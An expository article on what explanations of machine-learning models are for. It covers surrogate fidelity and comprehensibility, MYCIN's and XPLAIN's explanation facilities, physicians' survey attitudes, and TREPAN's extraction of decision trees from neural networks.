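# What Explanations Are For: Goals in Early Interpretable Machine Learning and Post-Hoc Explanation Methods

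## What it means to explain a model

A machine-learning model is a procedure, fitted to examples by a computer, that turns facts about a new case into a prediction. Explaining a model means telling a person, in terms they can follow, how it works or why it produced a particular output. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) calls a system interpretable if it can be explained or presented in a way a human can understand, and adds that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive. This description does not specify who the human is or what they intend to do with the explanation. Both omissions matter because people want explanations for different purposes, and an explanation that serves one purpose may be useless for another.

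Training a model, also called fitting it, starts with past cases whose answers are known. Each case consists of features, which are the facts that go in, and a label, which is the right answer. Google's *Supervised Learning* describes how the computer predicts each label from the features, measures how far the prediction is from the true value, and gradually adjusts the numbers inside the model to reduce that error. Nobody chooses those numbers by hand, and nothing in the process requires them to make sense to a reader.

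Take an invented lender. From its records of old loans it uses two features, the borrower's income and the number of payments the borrower has missed, and a label for whether the borrower repaid. Training yields three numbers, and the lender approves any application that scores zero or above:

score = −2 + 0.5 × income (in tens of thousands) − 1 × missed payments

An applicant with an income of 40,000 and one missed payment scores −2 + 2 − 1 = −1, so the lender refuses the loan.

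### Models that people can read and models that they cannot

Anyone can check that refusal by hand. The same formula also shows that, for every other applicant, more income always helps and one missed payment cancels out 20,000 of income. A model like this, simple enough in form for a person to read directly, is an interpretable model. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) found in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* that researchers generally accept three forms as readable: linear formulas like the lender's, if-then rules, and decision trees, which apply a series of tests to a case to reach an answer.

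A model with a simple form can still be too large to understand. A reader can look up any one weight in a linear formula with four hundred features, but nobody can hold the whole formula in mind. Christoph Molnar's *Methods Overview*, a chapter of his textbook on interpretable machine learning, reserves the phrase "entirely interpretable" for very short trees and formulas with very few terms, "if at all". In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) puts the limit at about seven items. She also argues that interpretability can have no all-purpose definition, since what makes a model readable depends on the field where it is used.

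A black box is a model whose workings a person cannot follow. According to Rudin, this can happen because the model is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. If the lender refused to publish its three numbers, the formula would be a black box to the applicant, even though it is simple. Publishing the numbers would solve that problem, but publication would do little to explain a neural network, which passes its input through many layers that each multiply by learned weights and then apply a non-linear step. According to Molnar, a single prediction can take millions of multiplications. The non-linear steps make the network as hard to follow as the number of weights does, because they make the effect of one feature depend on the values of the others. A network trained on the lender's records might count a missed payment heavily at one income and hardly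 at all at another, so no single number in the network would give the effect of a missed payment.

The usual reason for using such a model is accuracy. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, point out that requiring a model to be readable narrows the choice of models, which can lower predictive accuracy when the underlying relationships are complex. Rudin calls the idea that this trade-off is necessary a myth. She argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on tables of meaningful features, and in her own work on failures of New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. She grants that neural networks have brought major gains in computer vision. The two positions differ less than they seem to, and Rudin's argument is strongest for data like the lender's, which have two meaningful columns.

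### Explanations made after training

People who want to keep an existing black box can still look for a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the model's behaviour that a separate procedure produces after training. Many such procedures feed the model inputs, record the outputs, and build the account from these pairs without looking inside the model. The account may be a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to a prediction, or a counterfactual explanation, which states a small change to the input that would have changed the outcome.

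Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as the refusal of a particular applicant, and a global explanation covers the whole model. The distinction hardly matters for the lender's formula, since the same three numbers provide both, but it matters for a neural network because a correct account of one refusal may not hold for the next applicant. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that global explanations suit people looking for bias or scientific knowledge, and that local ones suit people who need a justification for a specific decision.

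A surrogate is a simple, readable model trained to imitate a complex black box. The analyst runs a set of inputs through the black box, then trains the surrogate on those inputs, using the black box's outputs as labels instead of the true answers. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes a global surrogate, fitted to all the training data, from a local one, fitted only to inputs close to the case being explained and valid only near that case.

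Suppose an outsider cannot see the lender's formula but knows its decisions on ten applicants. Six had missed no payments, and the lender approved five of them and refused the sixth, whose income was 30,000. The other four had each missed at least one payment and earned 50,000 or less, and the lender refused them all. The outsider proposes a surrogate rule that the lender refuses anyone who has missed a payment and approves everyone else. This rule agrees with the lender on nine of the ten applicants.

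That figure measures the surrogate's fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Guidotti and colleagues note that researchers measure fidelity with the same scores as accuracy, except that the black box's output takes the place of the truth. A surrogate can therefore have perfect fidelity to a model that is wrong about the world. For models that output a quantity, a common score is

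R² = 1 − (mean squared difference between surrogate and model) ÷ (variance of the model's outputs),

which equals 1 when the two always agree and falls to 0 when the surrogate does no better than a constant guess at the model's average output.

The outsider's rule is also one that anyone can grasp at once. Comprehensibility is how easily a person can inspect and understand a model or an explanation. Researchers mostly estimate it by size, such as the depth of a tree, the number of rules, or the number of conditions in a rule. Guidotti and colleagues found no work in their review that had timed people as they tried to understand an explanation.

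Fidelity and comprehensibility conflict. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes designing a surrogate as minimising the sum of two penalties, one for disagreement with the black box and one for complexity, with the designer choosing their relative weight. The outsider could add a second condition to the rule, that the lender also refuses anyone who earns under 40,000. The longer rule matches all ten decisions but is still wrong about the formula. It would refuse someone with an income of 100,000 and one missed payment, who scores 2 under the formula and gets the loan. Fidelity always depends on the cases used to measure it. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, show that a surrogate which covers only a neighbourhood of cases can reach better combinations of simplicity and fidelity than one which covers them all.

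Rudin goes further, arguing that every explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation with perfect fidelity would simply be the model. Someone who relies on an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time does not know which 10% is wrong. This argument applies most strongly to surrogates, because a counterfactual explanation can be exactly right about the one change it names, and anyone can check it by running the altered input through the model. Rudin's deeper objection is that a surrogate may reproduce a model's outputs using different features, and no agreement score can rule this out. She imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. A surrogate that used race could mimic the model fairly well, and would lead a judge to believe that the model uses race when it does not.

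### One refusal, several questions

People who ask why the lender refused the loan might want to know different things. The loan officer has to decide whether to follow or overrule the model, so she wants to know whether −1 is a sensible score for this applicant. An engineer wants to know whether something broke, for instance whether the missed payment belongs to another customer with the same name. A regulator cares less about this applicant than about whether the rule treats some group unlawfully. The applicant wants to know what counted against the application and what to change before the next one. An economist may have no interest in the lender and want to know whether people who miss a payment are more likely to default, and why.

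Four main goals lie behind these questions. Explanations can support trust, meaning that people rely on a model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. They can help with debugging, which means finding and fixing a model's faults. They can serve compliance by giving regulators and the people affected by a decision what the law entitles them to know. And they can contribute to scientific understanding when a researcher uses a model to learn about the world that produced the data.

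Molnar's *Goals of Interpretability* treats interpretability as a means to an end, and notes that researchers who propose a new method rarely discuss which end it serves. Molnar includes himself, because his own textbook had no chapter on goals until its third edition.

### Fidelity and usefulness

Most of these goals require fidelity. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the example of a developer who uses an explanation to find the source of a wrong prediction. If the explanation misdescribes the model, the developer repairs the wrong thing. Fidelity can be measured in more than one way. One common test keeps only the features that an explanation names and checks whether the model's output stays the same. Another deletes those features and checks whether the output changes. Suppose a lender refuses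 anyone with either a missed payment or a past bankruptcy, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only the missed payment passes the first test, because the missed payment is enough for a refusal, but fails the second, because the bankruptcy would still lead to a refusal. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and they argue that the choice between measures must depend partly on the purpose of the explanation.

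An explanation can be faithful to the model and still fail its user. Murdoch and colleagues treat relevance separately from fidelity, and call an interpretation relevant only if it gives a particular audience insight into the problem that audience has chosen. Chander and Srinivasan (2019), in *Creation of User Friendly Datasets*, give an example similar to the invented lender. An engineer checking a model may find it useful to learn that it refused person A because A's profile resembled that of person B, whom it also refused, but person A can do nothing with that information. Even the lender's complete formula, which has perfect fidelity by definition, cannot show the engineer that the missed payment belongs to somebody else, because the arithmetic is correct and the error is in the data. Nor does it give the applicant grounds to dispute whether one missed payment should count as much as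 20,000 of income. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, argue more generally that a description of a model is irrelevant to someone who wants to contest a decision if it leaves out the value judgements built into the system.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the goal of trust directly. In four studies, 3,800 lay participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but the model was shown with either two features or eight, and with or without its weights. The weights were a faithful explanation because they were part of the model itself. Participants who saw the two-feature version with its weights were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow it more closely when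 that would have helped them. In the first study, people who could see the weights were also less likely to correct the model when it greatly overpriced two odd apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers suspected information overload, and when they added a note pointing out the odd apartments, the difference nearly disappeared. So the weights were comprehensible, in the sense that people could use them to predict the model's output, but they did not help people rely on the model appropriately.

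Explanations can also fail to provide scientific understanding because they describe the model, and the world only indirectly. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to the network. The surrogate matched the network closely, with an R² of 0.92. Against the actual costs, the network scored 0.87 and the surrogate only 0.67, while an ordinary linear model that Eshbaugh fitted directly to the costs scored 0.78. Some gap between the two linear models was expected, since only the ordinary one was fitted to the costs, but this gap is large enough to matter, though it comes from one dataset. A researcher who wanted to know what drives insurance costs, and who trusted the surrogate because of its 0.92, would have done better to ignore the network and use the ordinary linear model.

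## Why expert systems had to explain themselves

Researchers took up explanation as a topic of its own while building expert systems, programs of the 1970s and 1980s that gave specialist advice. Specialists described how they reasoned, and programmers turned the descriptions into if-then rules rather than training the programs on past cases. A Stanford group built MYCIN, one of the best-known expert systems, to help physicians choose antibiotics for patients with meningitis or bacteria in the blood. Anyone with some medical training could read a single MYCIN rule. But a physician who consulted the program saw only a long series of questions and then some advice, with no sign of what any question was for.

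### How MYCIN answered questions

Each MYCIN rule linked evidence to a conclusion. Under Rule 009, for example, being round and gram-negative (a result on a standard staining test) was strong evidence that an organism was *Neisseria*. The rule had a certainty factor of 0.8, on a scale from −1 (known to be false) to +1 (known to be true).

The program worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism, by looking up the rules that could achieve it. The conditions of those rules became new goals, which the program pursued through further rules or by asking the physician. Every question therefore came from a rule the program was trying at that moment.

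Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, describe how this made possible a simple debugging aid, a RULE command that Shortliffe added to display the current rule in LISP, the system's programming language. At their weekly meetings, the researchers realised that the same rule in English would give a physician a partial justification for the system's question, so they wrote a translator. Scott, Clancey and colleagues explain in *Methods for Generating Explanations* (1977) that the rules drew on a library of only 60 building blocks. Each block had an English template with blanks, so a new rule made from the standard blocks needed no new text.

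Gorry (1973) set a higher standard in *Computer-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making*, published the same year as the first journal article on MYCIN. His group at MIT had written a program that used decision analysis to give good advice on acute kidney failure, but he doubted that decision analysis alone could support a useful clinical program. He argued that if experts were to use and improve a program directly, it had to identify the steps and facts behind a deduction, in terms a physician could understand, "so that he can correct one or more of them". Gorry had in mind the expert who helps to build a program. Buchanan and Shortliffe thought the physicians who would eventually consult it needed explanations too, and they admit that the RULE command, which showed one rule in isolation, did not meet Gorry's standard.

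Randall Davis extended the RULE command in his thesis work on TEIRESIAS, a program that helped experts add and correct rules. His replacement, WHY, showed the goal that the current question served and, if the user repeated the command, the goal above that. He also added HOW, which went back down the chain of reasoning to show where a fact had come from. Both commands relied on a history tree that the program built during the consultation. For every goal, the tree recorded the question asked or the rules tried, which rules had succeeded, and why the others had failed.

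Scott and colleagues print a short exchange that uses both commands. By the fifteenth question the program has on record that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. It asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN prints the goal, which is to determine the organism's category. It then prints Rule 037, with the three conditions it has already established separated from the one still open. If the infection did not come from the hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. A second WHY goes up a level. The category matters because Rule 003 can identify the organism by comparing it with known members of its category. The physician has now seen this chain:

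infection caught in hospital? → Rule 037 → category of the organism → Rule 003 → identity of the organism

The physician then asks HOW the program established the organism's behaviour with oxygen. MYCIN cites Rule 027, which gave 0.8 for growth with or without oxygen and 0.2 for growth only without it. When asked HOW it established the staining result, MYCIN prints "You said so" and the number of the question. A physician who had typed in the wrong staining result could find the mistake from this reply, whereas the lender's formula could not show an engineer that a missed payment belonged to another customer.

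After the consultation, the physician could type questions in ordinary English, which MYCIN matched against about 50 patterns and a dictionary of about 1,400 words. It could also explain why it had not reached a particular conclusion. To answer why it had ruled out streptococcus, for instance, it looked for rules that would have led to streptococcus and reported why they had not applied.

These answers were perfectly faithful to the steps they covered, because the program read them off its own rules and records. But each answer covered little. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) note in *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems* that a user who wanted the overall line of reasoning had to ask for every rule involved. MYCIN could summarise several rules at once, but the user had to add a number to the WHY command to set the level of detail, and few did.

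### Five reasons to explain

Looking back in 1984, Buchanan and Shortliffe gave five overlapping reasons for wanting an expert system to explain its reasoning: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Builders have to understand the knowledge in the system to maintain it, and users have to understand it to use it well. People need explanations for debugging because they assemble a rule base piece by piece and have to see what each addition does. Explanations also educate users, and people who learn something from a system are likely to use it again.

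The last two reasons, acceptance and persuasion, are similar. Acceptance means convincing potential users and managers that the system's conclusions are reasonable. If they follow its reasoning on several test cases and find it sensible, they will be more likely to trust it on new ones. Persuasion means convincing a user that the conclusions are correct. Buchanan and Shortliffe tie this to the physician's moral and legal responsibility for what follows from a treatment, even when a program recommended it. Physicians must therefore understand why a recommendation is appropriate, and sometimes they need persuading that it is. An earlier list by Wallis and Shortliffe reserves persuasion for advice the user did not expect.

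The argument from responsibility supports more than persuasion. A physician who will answer for the outcome needs to be able to reject bad advice as well as accept good advice, and an explanation that only ever persuades is dangerous when the program is wrong. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) argues that expert systems run on rules of thumb that fail in unusual cases, and that an explanation can help a user notice when a case lies outside the system's competence. This goal is closer to appropriate reliance than to acceptance. The five reasons also matter to different people. Debugging mainly concerns builders and persuasion concerns physicians, and later writers turned this division into separate lists for developers and users.

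### What physicians said they wanted

As its work on explanation took shape, the Stanford group had formed the intuition that physicians would accept a program like MYCIN more readily if it explained itself. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, checked by asking 146 of them. Their questionnaire included 15 statements about what a computer consultant should be able to do, and physicians rated each from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). These are seven of the average ratings:

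| The system should ... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| demand little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

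Explanation ranked first of the fifteen items, and physicians disagreed about it less than about any other. The survey does not show that they cared more about explanation than about accuracy, because they were never asked to choose between a more accurate system and one that explained itself better. The two items on error set perfection as the standard, and a physician who rejects that standard may still want a system to be right as often as a good colleague. Teach and Shortliffe also read the answers this way, and they recommend that designers aim for the level of a human expert rather than 100% accuracy. They add that physicians will reject a system that gives advice dogmatically, even if its diagnoses are impressive.

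The sample was also unusual. Of the 146 physicians, 85 had registered for a Stanford tutorial on medical computing and filled in the questionnaire before attending. The other 61 were Stanford faculty members and affiliated physicians, from a group of 149 with a response rate of 41%. Teach and Shortliffe concede that they cannot generalise with certainty to physicians nationally, but they see no reason to expect very different results from a national survey. Two results support this view. Demands varied little between groups of physicians with quite different expectations of computers, and the half of the tutorial participants who answered again afterwards made higher demands overall but ranked them in much the same order.

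These findings cover only what physicians said they wanted. The survey did not record whether physicians who had explanations read them, or whether they made better decisions as a result. It also did not ask what kind of explanation physicians wanted, a question that had begun to trouble MYCIN's developers by 1981.

### What the rules left out

Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, describes building GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. He was surprised by how little MYCIN's existing explanations could help a student, since the rules came from experts and MYCIN could already explain them in English.

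One of his examples is the rule that a patient under eight should not receive the antibiotic tetracycline. A trace can report that this rule fired, and that the patient's age was the cause. The reason for the rule appears nowhere in the program:

tetracycline in a young child → the drug settles in growing bones → discoloured teeth → an undesirable change to the body → do not prescribe

Clancey calls this missing material support knowledge, meaning the facts that justify a rule. MYCIN could work without it, because the steps between the child's age and the decision hardly vary from one patient to the next. A physician needs it in unusual cases, because the rule alone doesn't indicate that breaking it might ever be right. If a child has an infection that might be fatal, stained teeth are a minor harm by comparison, and a physician who knows why the rule exists can decide to break it.

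MYCIN's rules also left out strategy. Suppose a student wants to know why MYCIN asked about alcoholism before it asked about steroids. A good teacher would give a reason, such as considering the common causes of a disease before the rare ones. But MYCIN tried rules in the order people had entered them, and the alcoholism rule was number 535 while the steroids rule was number 543. The conditions within a rule were often ordered deliberately, so that the program would establish, for instance, that the patient had meningitis before asking whether it was bacterial. However, nothing in the rule showed whether the order was planned or accidental.

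Even a complete printout of a rule could mislead in this way. The alcoholism rule has five conditions, one of which is that the patient is over 17. The rule's author included it on the social assumption that children are not alcoholics, which keeps the program from asking a pointless question, but a reader might take age for medical evidence about which bacteria are likely. According to Clancey, the certainty factors on causal rules generally combined how likely a cause was with how important it was to consider that cause when choosing a treatment. A physician who saw a factor of 0.8 could not separate the two.

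The gaps also made the rules harder to repair. In an earlier version of the analysis, *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System* (1981), Clancey reports that people other than the original authors found it difficult to modify the rule set. When he reorganised it for a successor, NEOMYCIN, he needed many hours with those authors to work out what the conditions were for. Gorry had demanded that experts be able to correct a program's steps. An expert could use WHY and HOW to find a step, but to correct it, the expert also had to know what its author had been trying to achieve.

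Clancey proposed storing the missing reasons alongside MYCIN's rules instead of writing them into the rules. He suspected that a single set of rules could not serve both as an efficient route to a diagnosis and as a model of the disease. Physicians often cannot explain why a rule they follow is correct, or can do so only slowly and tentatively. Many steps in a disease process also cannot be observed directly, so a program that reasoned through all of them would often be slower at diagnosis and no better. A demonstration program restated the evidence in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the usual course of an infection, from the organism's entry into the body to the first symptoms. For the alcoholism rule, it printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and weakens the patient's resistance.

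Every step in a causal chain contains smaller steps, so it is still unclear how detailed an explanation should be. Explaining the tetracycline rule in full soon requires the theory of chemical bonds, but most people are satisfied once they know that the drug harms teeth. Wallis and Shortliffe designed a prototype to adjust the detail to the user. Users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10, and the system's builders gave each concept a number for its complexity. The program left out intermediate concepts that were too simple or too complex for the user. If someone at level 3 asked how overactive parathyroid glands cause kidney stones, the program answered that they raise the level of calcium in the blood. If the user asked for more detail, it added the breakdown of bone and the calcium in the urine.

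An explanation can help students learn even if it is false. Medical students had long learned that bacteria "eat glucose", which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Biologists later discredited this account, but Clancey still considered it a useful memory aid. It would be a poor guide, though, for anyone trying to correct the rule that links low glucose to bacterial meningitis.

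### Recording the reasons

Swartout found the same problem in the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose toxic dose is not far above its useful one. In 1979 he asked medical students and fellows to run the program and ask him questions aloud. Some asked how it calculated a number, which it could explain by translating its code. Others asked why its advice made sense, such as why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout could explain that the patient had surgery coming up, which can make patients more sensitive to digitalis, but the program could not.

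When a user asked why it needed the level of calcium in the patient's blood, the advisor's standard reply was that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking the sensitivity due to calcium. This answer, like MYCIN's, traces the program's steps but doesn't justify them, which would require showing why each step is reasonable given the facts of the field. Swartout compares the program to a cook who can follow a recipe without knowing why it calls for baking powder. The programmer knew the medical reasons when writing the code, but they were lost because the code could run without them.

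His remedy was XPLAIN, a system that wrote the advisor program and recorded the reasoning behind it while doing so. XPLAIN started from a domain model and a set of domain principles. The domain model held facts about causes, for example that high calcium, low potassium and digitalis each increase the risk of a dangerous irregular heart rhythm. The domain principles held general methods. One method for anticipating a drug's toxic effects was to check whether the patient had any finding that causes the same danger as the drug, and to reduce the dose if so.

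To write the code for this step, XPLAIN searched the domain model for findings that fitted the pattern, and found high calcium and low potassium. For each one, it made a copy of the method with the finding and drug filled in, then broke the copy down into operations the computer could run. The record of this process linked each piece of the finished program to the principle and facts it came from. When a user asked why the program needed the potassium level, XPLAIN followed the link and translated the principle and facts into English. The user learned that the system was anticipating digitalis toxicity, that low potassium and digitalis can both make the dangerous heart rhythm more likely, and that the program would therefore reduce the dose if potassium was low.

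The method also gave some control over which steps each user saw. The old advisor's traces were full of bookkeeping steps that the computer needed but physicians found confusing, such as adding a condition to a list of reasons for a reduction. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) describes marking these steps as of interest only to programmers. The system then left them out of explanations for physicians, but someone maintaining the program could switch them back on.

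Writing the reasons down exposed a medical error. The old advisor treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as one of the conditions that make patients more sensitive to digitalis, and applied a reduction factor of 0.67. When Swartout tried to derive this step from the domain model, myxedema did not fit the pattern. The medical literature showed that the disease slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body, and the program should have accounted for this when calculating excretion. The old advisor's trace reported the step accurately, but no trace could have revealed the mistake, because the program was doing exactly what it had been written to do. Swartout found the error while building XPLAIN, so the case does not show that a physician reading XPLAIN's explanations would have noticed anything wrong.

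The evidence that XPLAIN's explanations worked is weaker than the evidence for the gap they were meant to fill. Swartout compared the old and new explanations, and the new ones clearly contain medical knowledge that the old ones lack, but this was not a trial with physicians. XPLAIN had rebuilt major portions of the advisor, but not all of it. Its justifications also depended on the accuracy of the domain model, so a false causal claim there would have produced a fluent but mistaken explanation.

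Swartout also considered working in the opposite direction, from a finished program back to the reasons behind it. The idea appealed to him because it might make any program explainable, even one written without explanation in mind. But he expected it to need about as much knowledge of the field as XPLAIN did, and more than one set of reasons might fit the same code. The problem is harder for a model trained on examples, because no programmer had a medical reason for each step. Researchers who later extracted readable rules from neural networks shared several of the expert-system builders' goals, but their rules could at best describe what a network computed, and someone else had to judge whether that computation made medical sense.

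## Readable rules and trees from learned models

The builders of expert systems had to get their rules from specialists, who often cannot say how they reach a decision. Donald Michie, in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, saw this as the critical problem and reviewed an alternative called induction, in which the specialist supplies example decisions and a program works out rules that fit them. Chilausky, Jacobsen and Michalski compared the two methods in 1976, using data on soybeans. An expert's handwritten rules diagnosed 83% of the test cases correctly, while rules that a program induced from an expert's examples diagnosed over 99%.

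When Clancey wanted to know what the conditions in MYCIN's rules were for, he could ask the people who had written them. A rule induced from data has no author who knows the reason for it, but a reader may find in it a pattern that no specialist had noticed.

Ryszard Michalski (1983), in *A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning*, made readability a requirement for programs of this kind. Under his comprehensibility postulate, the results of induction should be symbolic descriptions, "semantically and structurally similar to those a human expert might produce" from the same observations. A symbolic description consists of named conditions joined by words such as "and", "or" and "not". A reader should be able to grasp each part as a single chunk of information and put it directly into ordinary language. The rule "refuse anyone who has missed a payment" meets this requirement, but the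 weights inside a neural network do not, because most of them correspond to nothing that a loan officer has a word for. The postulate restricts only the form of the result, so a rule can resemble an expert's and still be new to the expert.

Michie proposed a stricter standard in 1988, with three levels. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it receives more data. It meets the strong criterion if it can also express what it has learned in symbolic form. The ultra-strong criterion also requires that people who study the result perform better than they would have after studying the data alone. A decision tree's form is enough to show that it meets the strong criterion, but testing the ultra-strong one requires an experiment with people, and few researchers ran one. According to *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Michie had defined machine learning by both predictive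 accuracy and comprehensibility, but definitions in the 1990s tended to keep only accuracy because it was easier to measure.

### Why extract rules from a network

Neural networks made the problem harder, because on some tasks they predicted better than programs that learned rules or trees. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting refined rules from knowledge-based neural networks*, compared a trained network to Fermat, who wrote that he had found a wonderful proof of his last theorem but did not include it. The network's accuracy shows that it has learned a real pattern, but its users cannot tell what the pattern is.

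*Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) defines rule extraction as the task of taking a trained network and its training data and producing a description that people can comprehend and that closely approximates the network's predictions. In later terminology, this description is a global surrogate. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers that proposed extraction methods. The first appeared in 1988, and many more followed in the 1990s. The field then declined, possibly because interest in neural networks had fallen, and has revived in recent years.

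Craven argues that training a network suits some problems better than learning a readable model directly. Some networks, for instance, can carry information from one time step to the next, which few symbolic learning programs of the time could do.

His thesis gives five reasons for wanting a comprehensible model. The first is validation, because users often want to know how a system reaches its decisions before they have confidence in it, especially in a field like medical diagnosis. The second is discovery, since a model may contain relationships whose importance nobody had recognised. Third, users sometimes want only an explanation of a single case. Fourth, someone who understands a model may see a better way to encode the features, and so improve its accuracy. The fifth is refinement, in which people start with a roughly correct theory, let a learning program correct it, and then need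 to read the corrections. For example, Towell and Shavlik's system KBANN used a neural network to revise rules that people had supplied.

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*, had already drawn up a list of six, which overlaps heavily with Craven's:

| Craven's thesis (1996) | The survey (1995) |
|---|---|
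| Validation | Use in safety-critical areas; verification and debugging of software |
| Discovery | Data exploration and the induction of scientific theories |
| Explanation of single cases | Explanation for users |
| Improving predictive accuracy | Improving how well networks generalise to new cases |
| Refinement of an existing theory | Knowledge acquisition for symbolic systems |

The last row is the loosest match. Refinement starts from rules that people already have, whereas knowledge acquisition takes new rules from a network for use in an expert system. The survey expresses the hope that extraction could relieve the builders of expert systems of their most expensive job.

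Both lists draw partly on Buchanan and Shortliffe's reasons for making expert systems explain themselves: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. The influence is clearest for acceptance. In a later chapter, *A review of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*, Andrews, Tickle and Diederich call even limited explanations "absolutely crucial" if users are to accept a system, citing a 1977 paper by Davis and colleagues. That is weak support for such a strong claim, since even the Stanford survey recorded only what physicians said they wanted.

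The same chapter also warns that rules extracted from a network could easily have the same faults as expert systems. In those systems, traces of fired rules could be repetitive, and a badly organised rule base with hundreds of conditions per rule was not transparent at all.

Debugging a network through extracted rules is less direct than debugging an expert system. An expert who found a bad rule in MYCIN could change the program's behavior by editing that rule. Editing a rule extracted from a network leaves the network unchanged, because the rule only describes it. Andrews, Tickle and Diederich suggest indirect repairs. If the rules show that the network had too few examples of some kind of case, the engineer can collect more and retrain it. If an input appears in no rule, the engineer can remove the parts of the network that handle it. They admit that extraction cannot prove that a network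 meets its specification. It only gives the engineer rules to compare with the specification.

Discovery was the main new goal. MYCIN's rules could educate a student, but some expert already knew everything in them. Neither of the new lists includes persuasion. Craven's validation is the closest goal, but it differs because a user who inspects a model to validate it may decide to reject it.

### How TREPAN builds a tree

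The main product of Craven's thesis was TREPAN, an algorithm that turns a trained network into a decision tree. Many earlier extraction methods were decompositional, meaning that they wrote rules for each unit inside the network and then combined them. Craven and Shavlik object in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* that many of these methods worked only on networks with a special design or training procedure. Others avoided these restrictions but assumed that every internal unit was roughly either on or off, and they tended to produce rule sets far too complex to read. TREPAN is pedagogical, meaning that it treats the network as a black box. It needs only the network's outputs, so it can also work on other kinds of opaque model.

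Like any surrogate, the algorithm first labels the training cases with the network's predictions. It then generates new cases and gets the network's predictions for those too, which an ordinary tree-learning program cannot do. The network serves as an oracle, and each generated case is a query.

TREPAN's queries must satisfy the constraints set by earlier tests in the tree. Suppose its first test on the invented lender's model separates applicants who have missed a payment from those who have not. To study the first group further, TREPAN generates applicants who have all missed a payment, drawing their incomes at random from the distribution in the lender's records. The outsider's surrogate rule went wrong because none of the ten known applicants combined a missed payment with a high income. TREPAN would generate such applicants, as long as somebody in the records had a high income, and querying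 the model would show that the lender approves them. This requires access to the model, which the outsider did not have.

Because TREPAN samples each feature separately, it can also generate people who could not exist, such as an eighteen-year-old with thirty years in the same job. Some of the tree's tests may then describe how the network classifies impossible cases.

Queries solve a problem with all trees learned directly from data. Each test divides the training cases into smaller groups, so the program has very few cases to use when choosing tests near the bottom of the tree. If 270 patients split evenly at every test, only about 17 remain in each group after four tests. In their experiments, Craven and Shavlik had TREPAN consider at least 1,000 cases, real and generated, before choosing any test.

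The order of growth matters because the finished tree has to be small. Most tree-learning programs follow one branch to its end before starting the next. TREPAN always expands the node, or branching point, where it can gain the most fidelity. It scores each node n by

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the node, and fidelity(n) is the estimated share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. The product is the share of all cases that arrive at the node and get the wrong answer there, judged by the network. If 40% of cases reach one node and the tree agrees with the network on 95% of them, the score is 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02. If only 10% reach another node but agreement there is 70%, the score is 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03, so TREPAN expands the second node first.

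TREPAN then searches for a test to use at the chosen node. Standard trees test one feature at a time, but TREPAN allows m-of-n tests, which a case passes if it meets at least m of n listed conditions. For example, a doctor might worry about any patient with at least two of chest pain, high blood pressure and a family history of heart disease. A standard tree would need five tests to express this rule, because it has to spell out the different ways of having two of the three.

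There are too many possible m-of-n tests to try them all, so TREPAN searches greedily. It starts from the single-feature test that best separates the network's classes, then adds one condition at a time. With each addition it can keep the threshold, turning 2-of-{a, b} into 2-of-{a, b, c}, or raise it by one, turning 2-of-{a, b, c} into 3-of-{a, b, c, d}. It compares the results using the same measure of separation. This search is fast, but it can miss a better test that would take several steps to reach.

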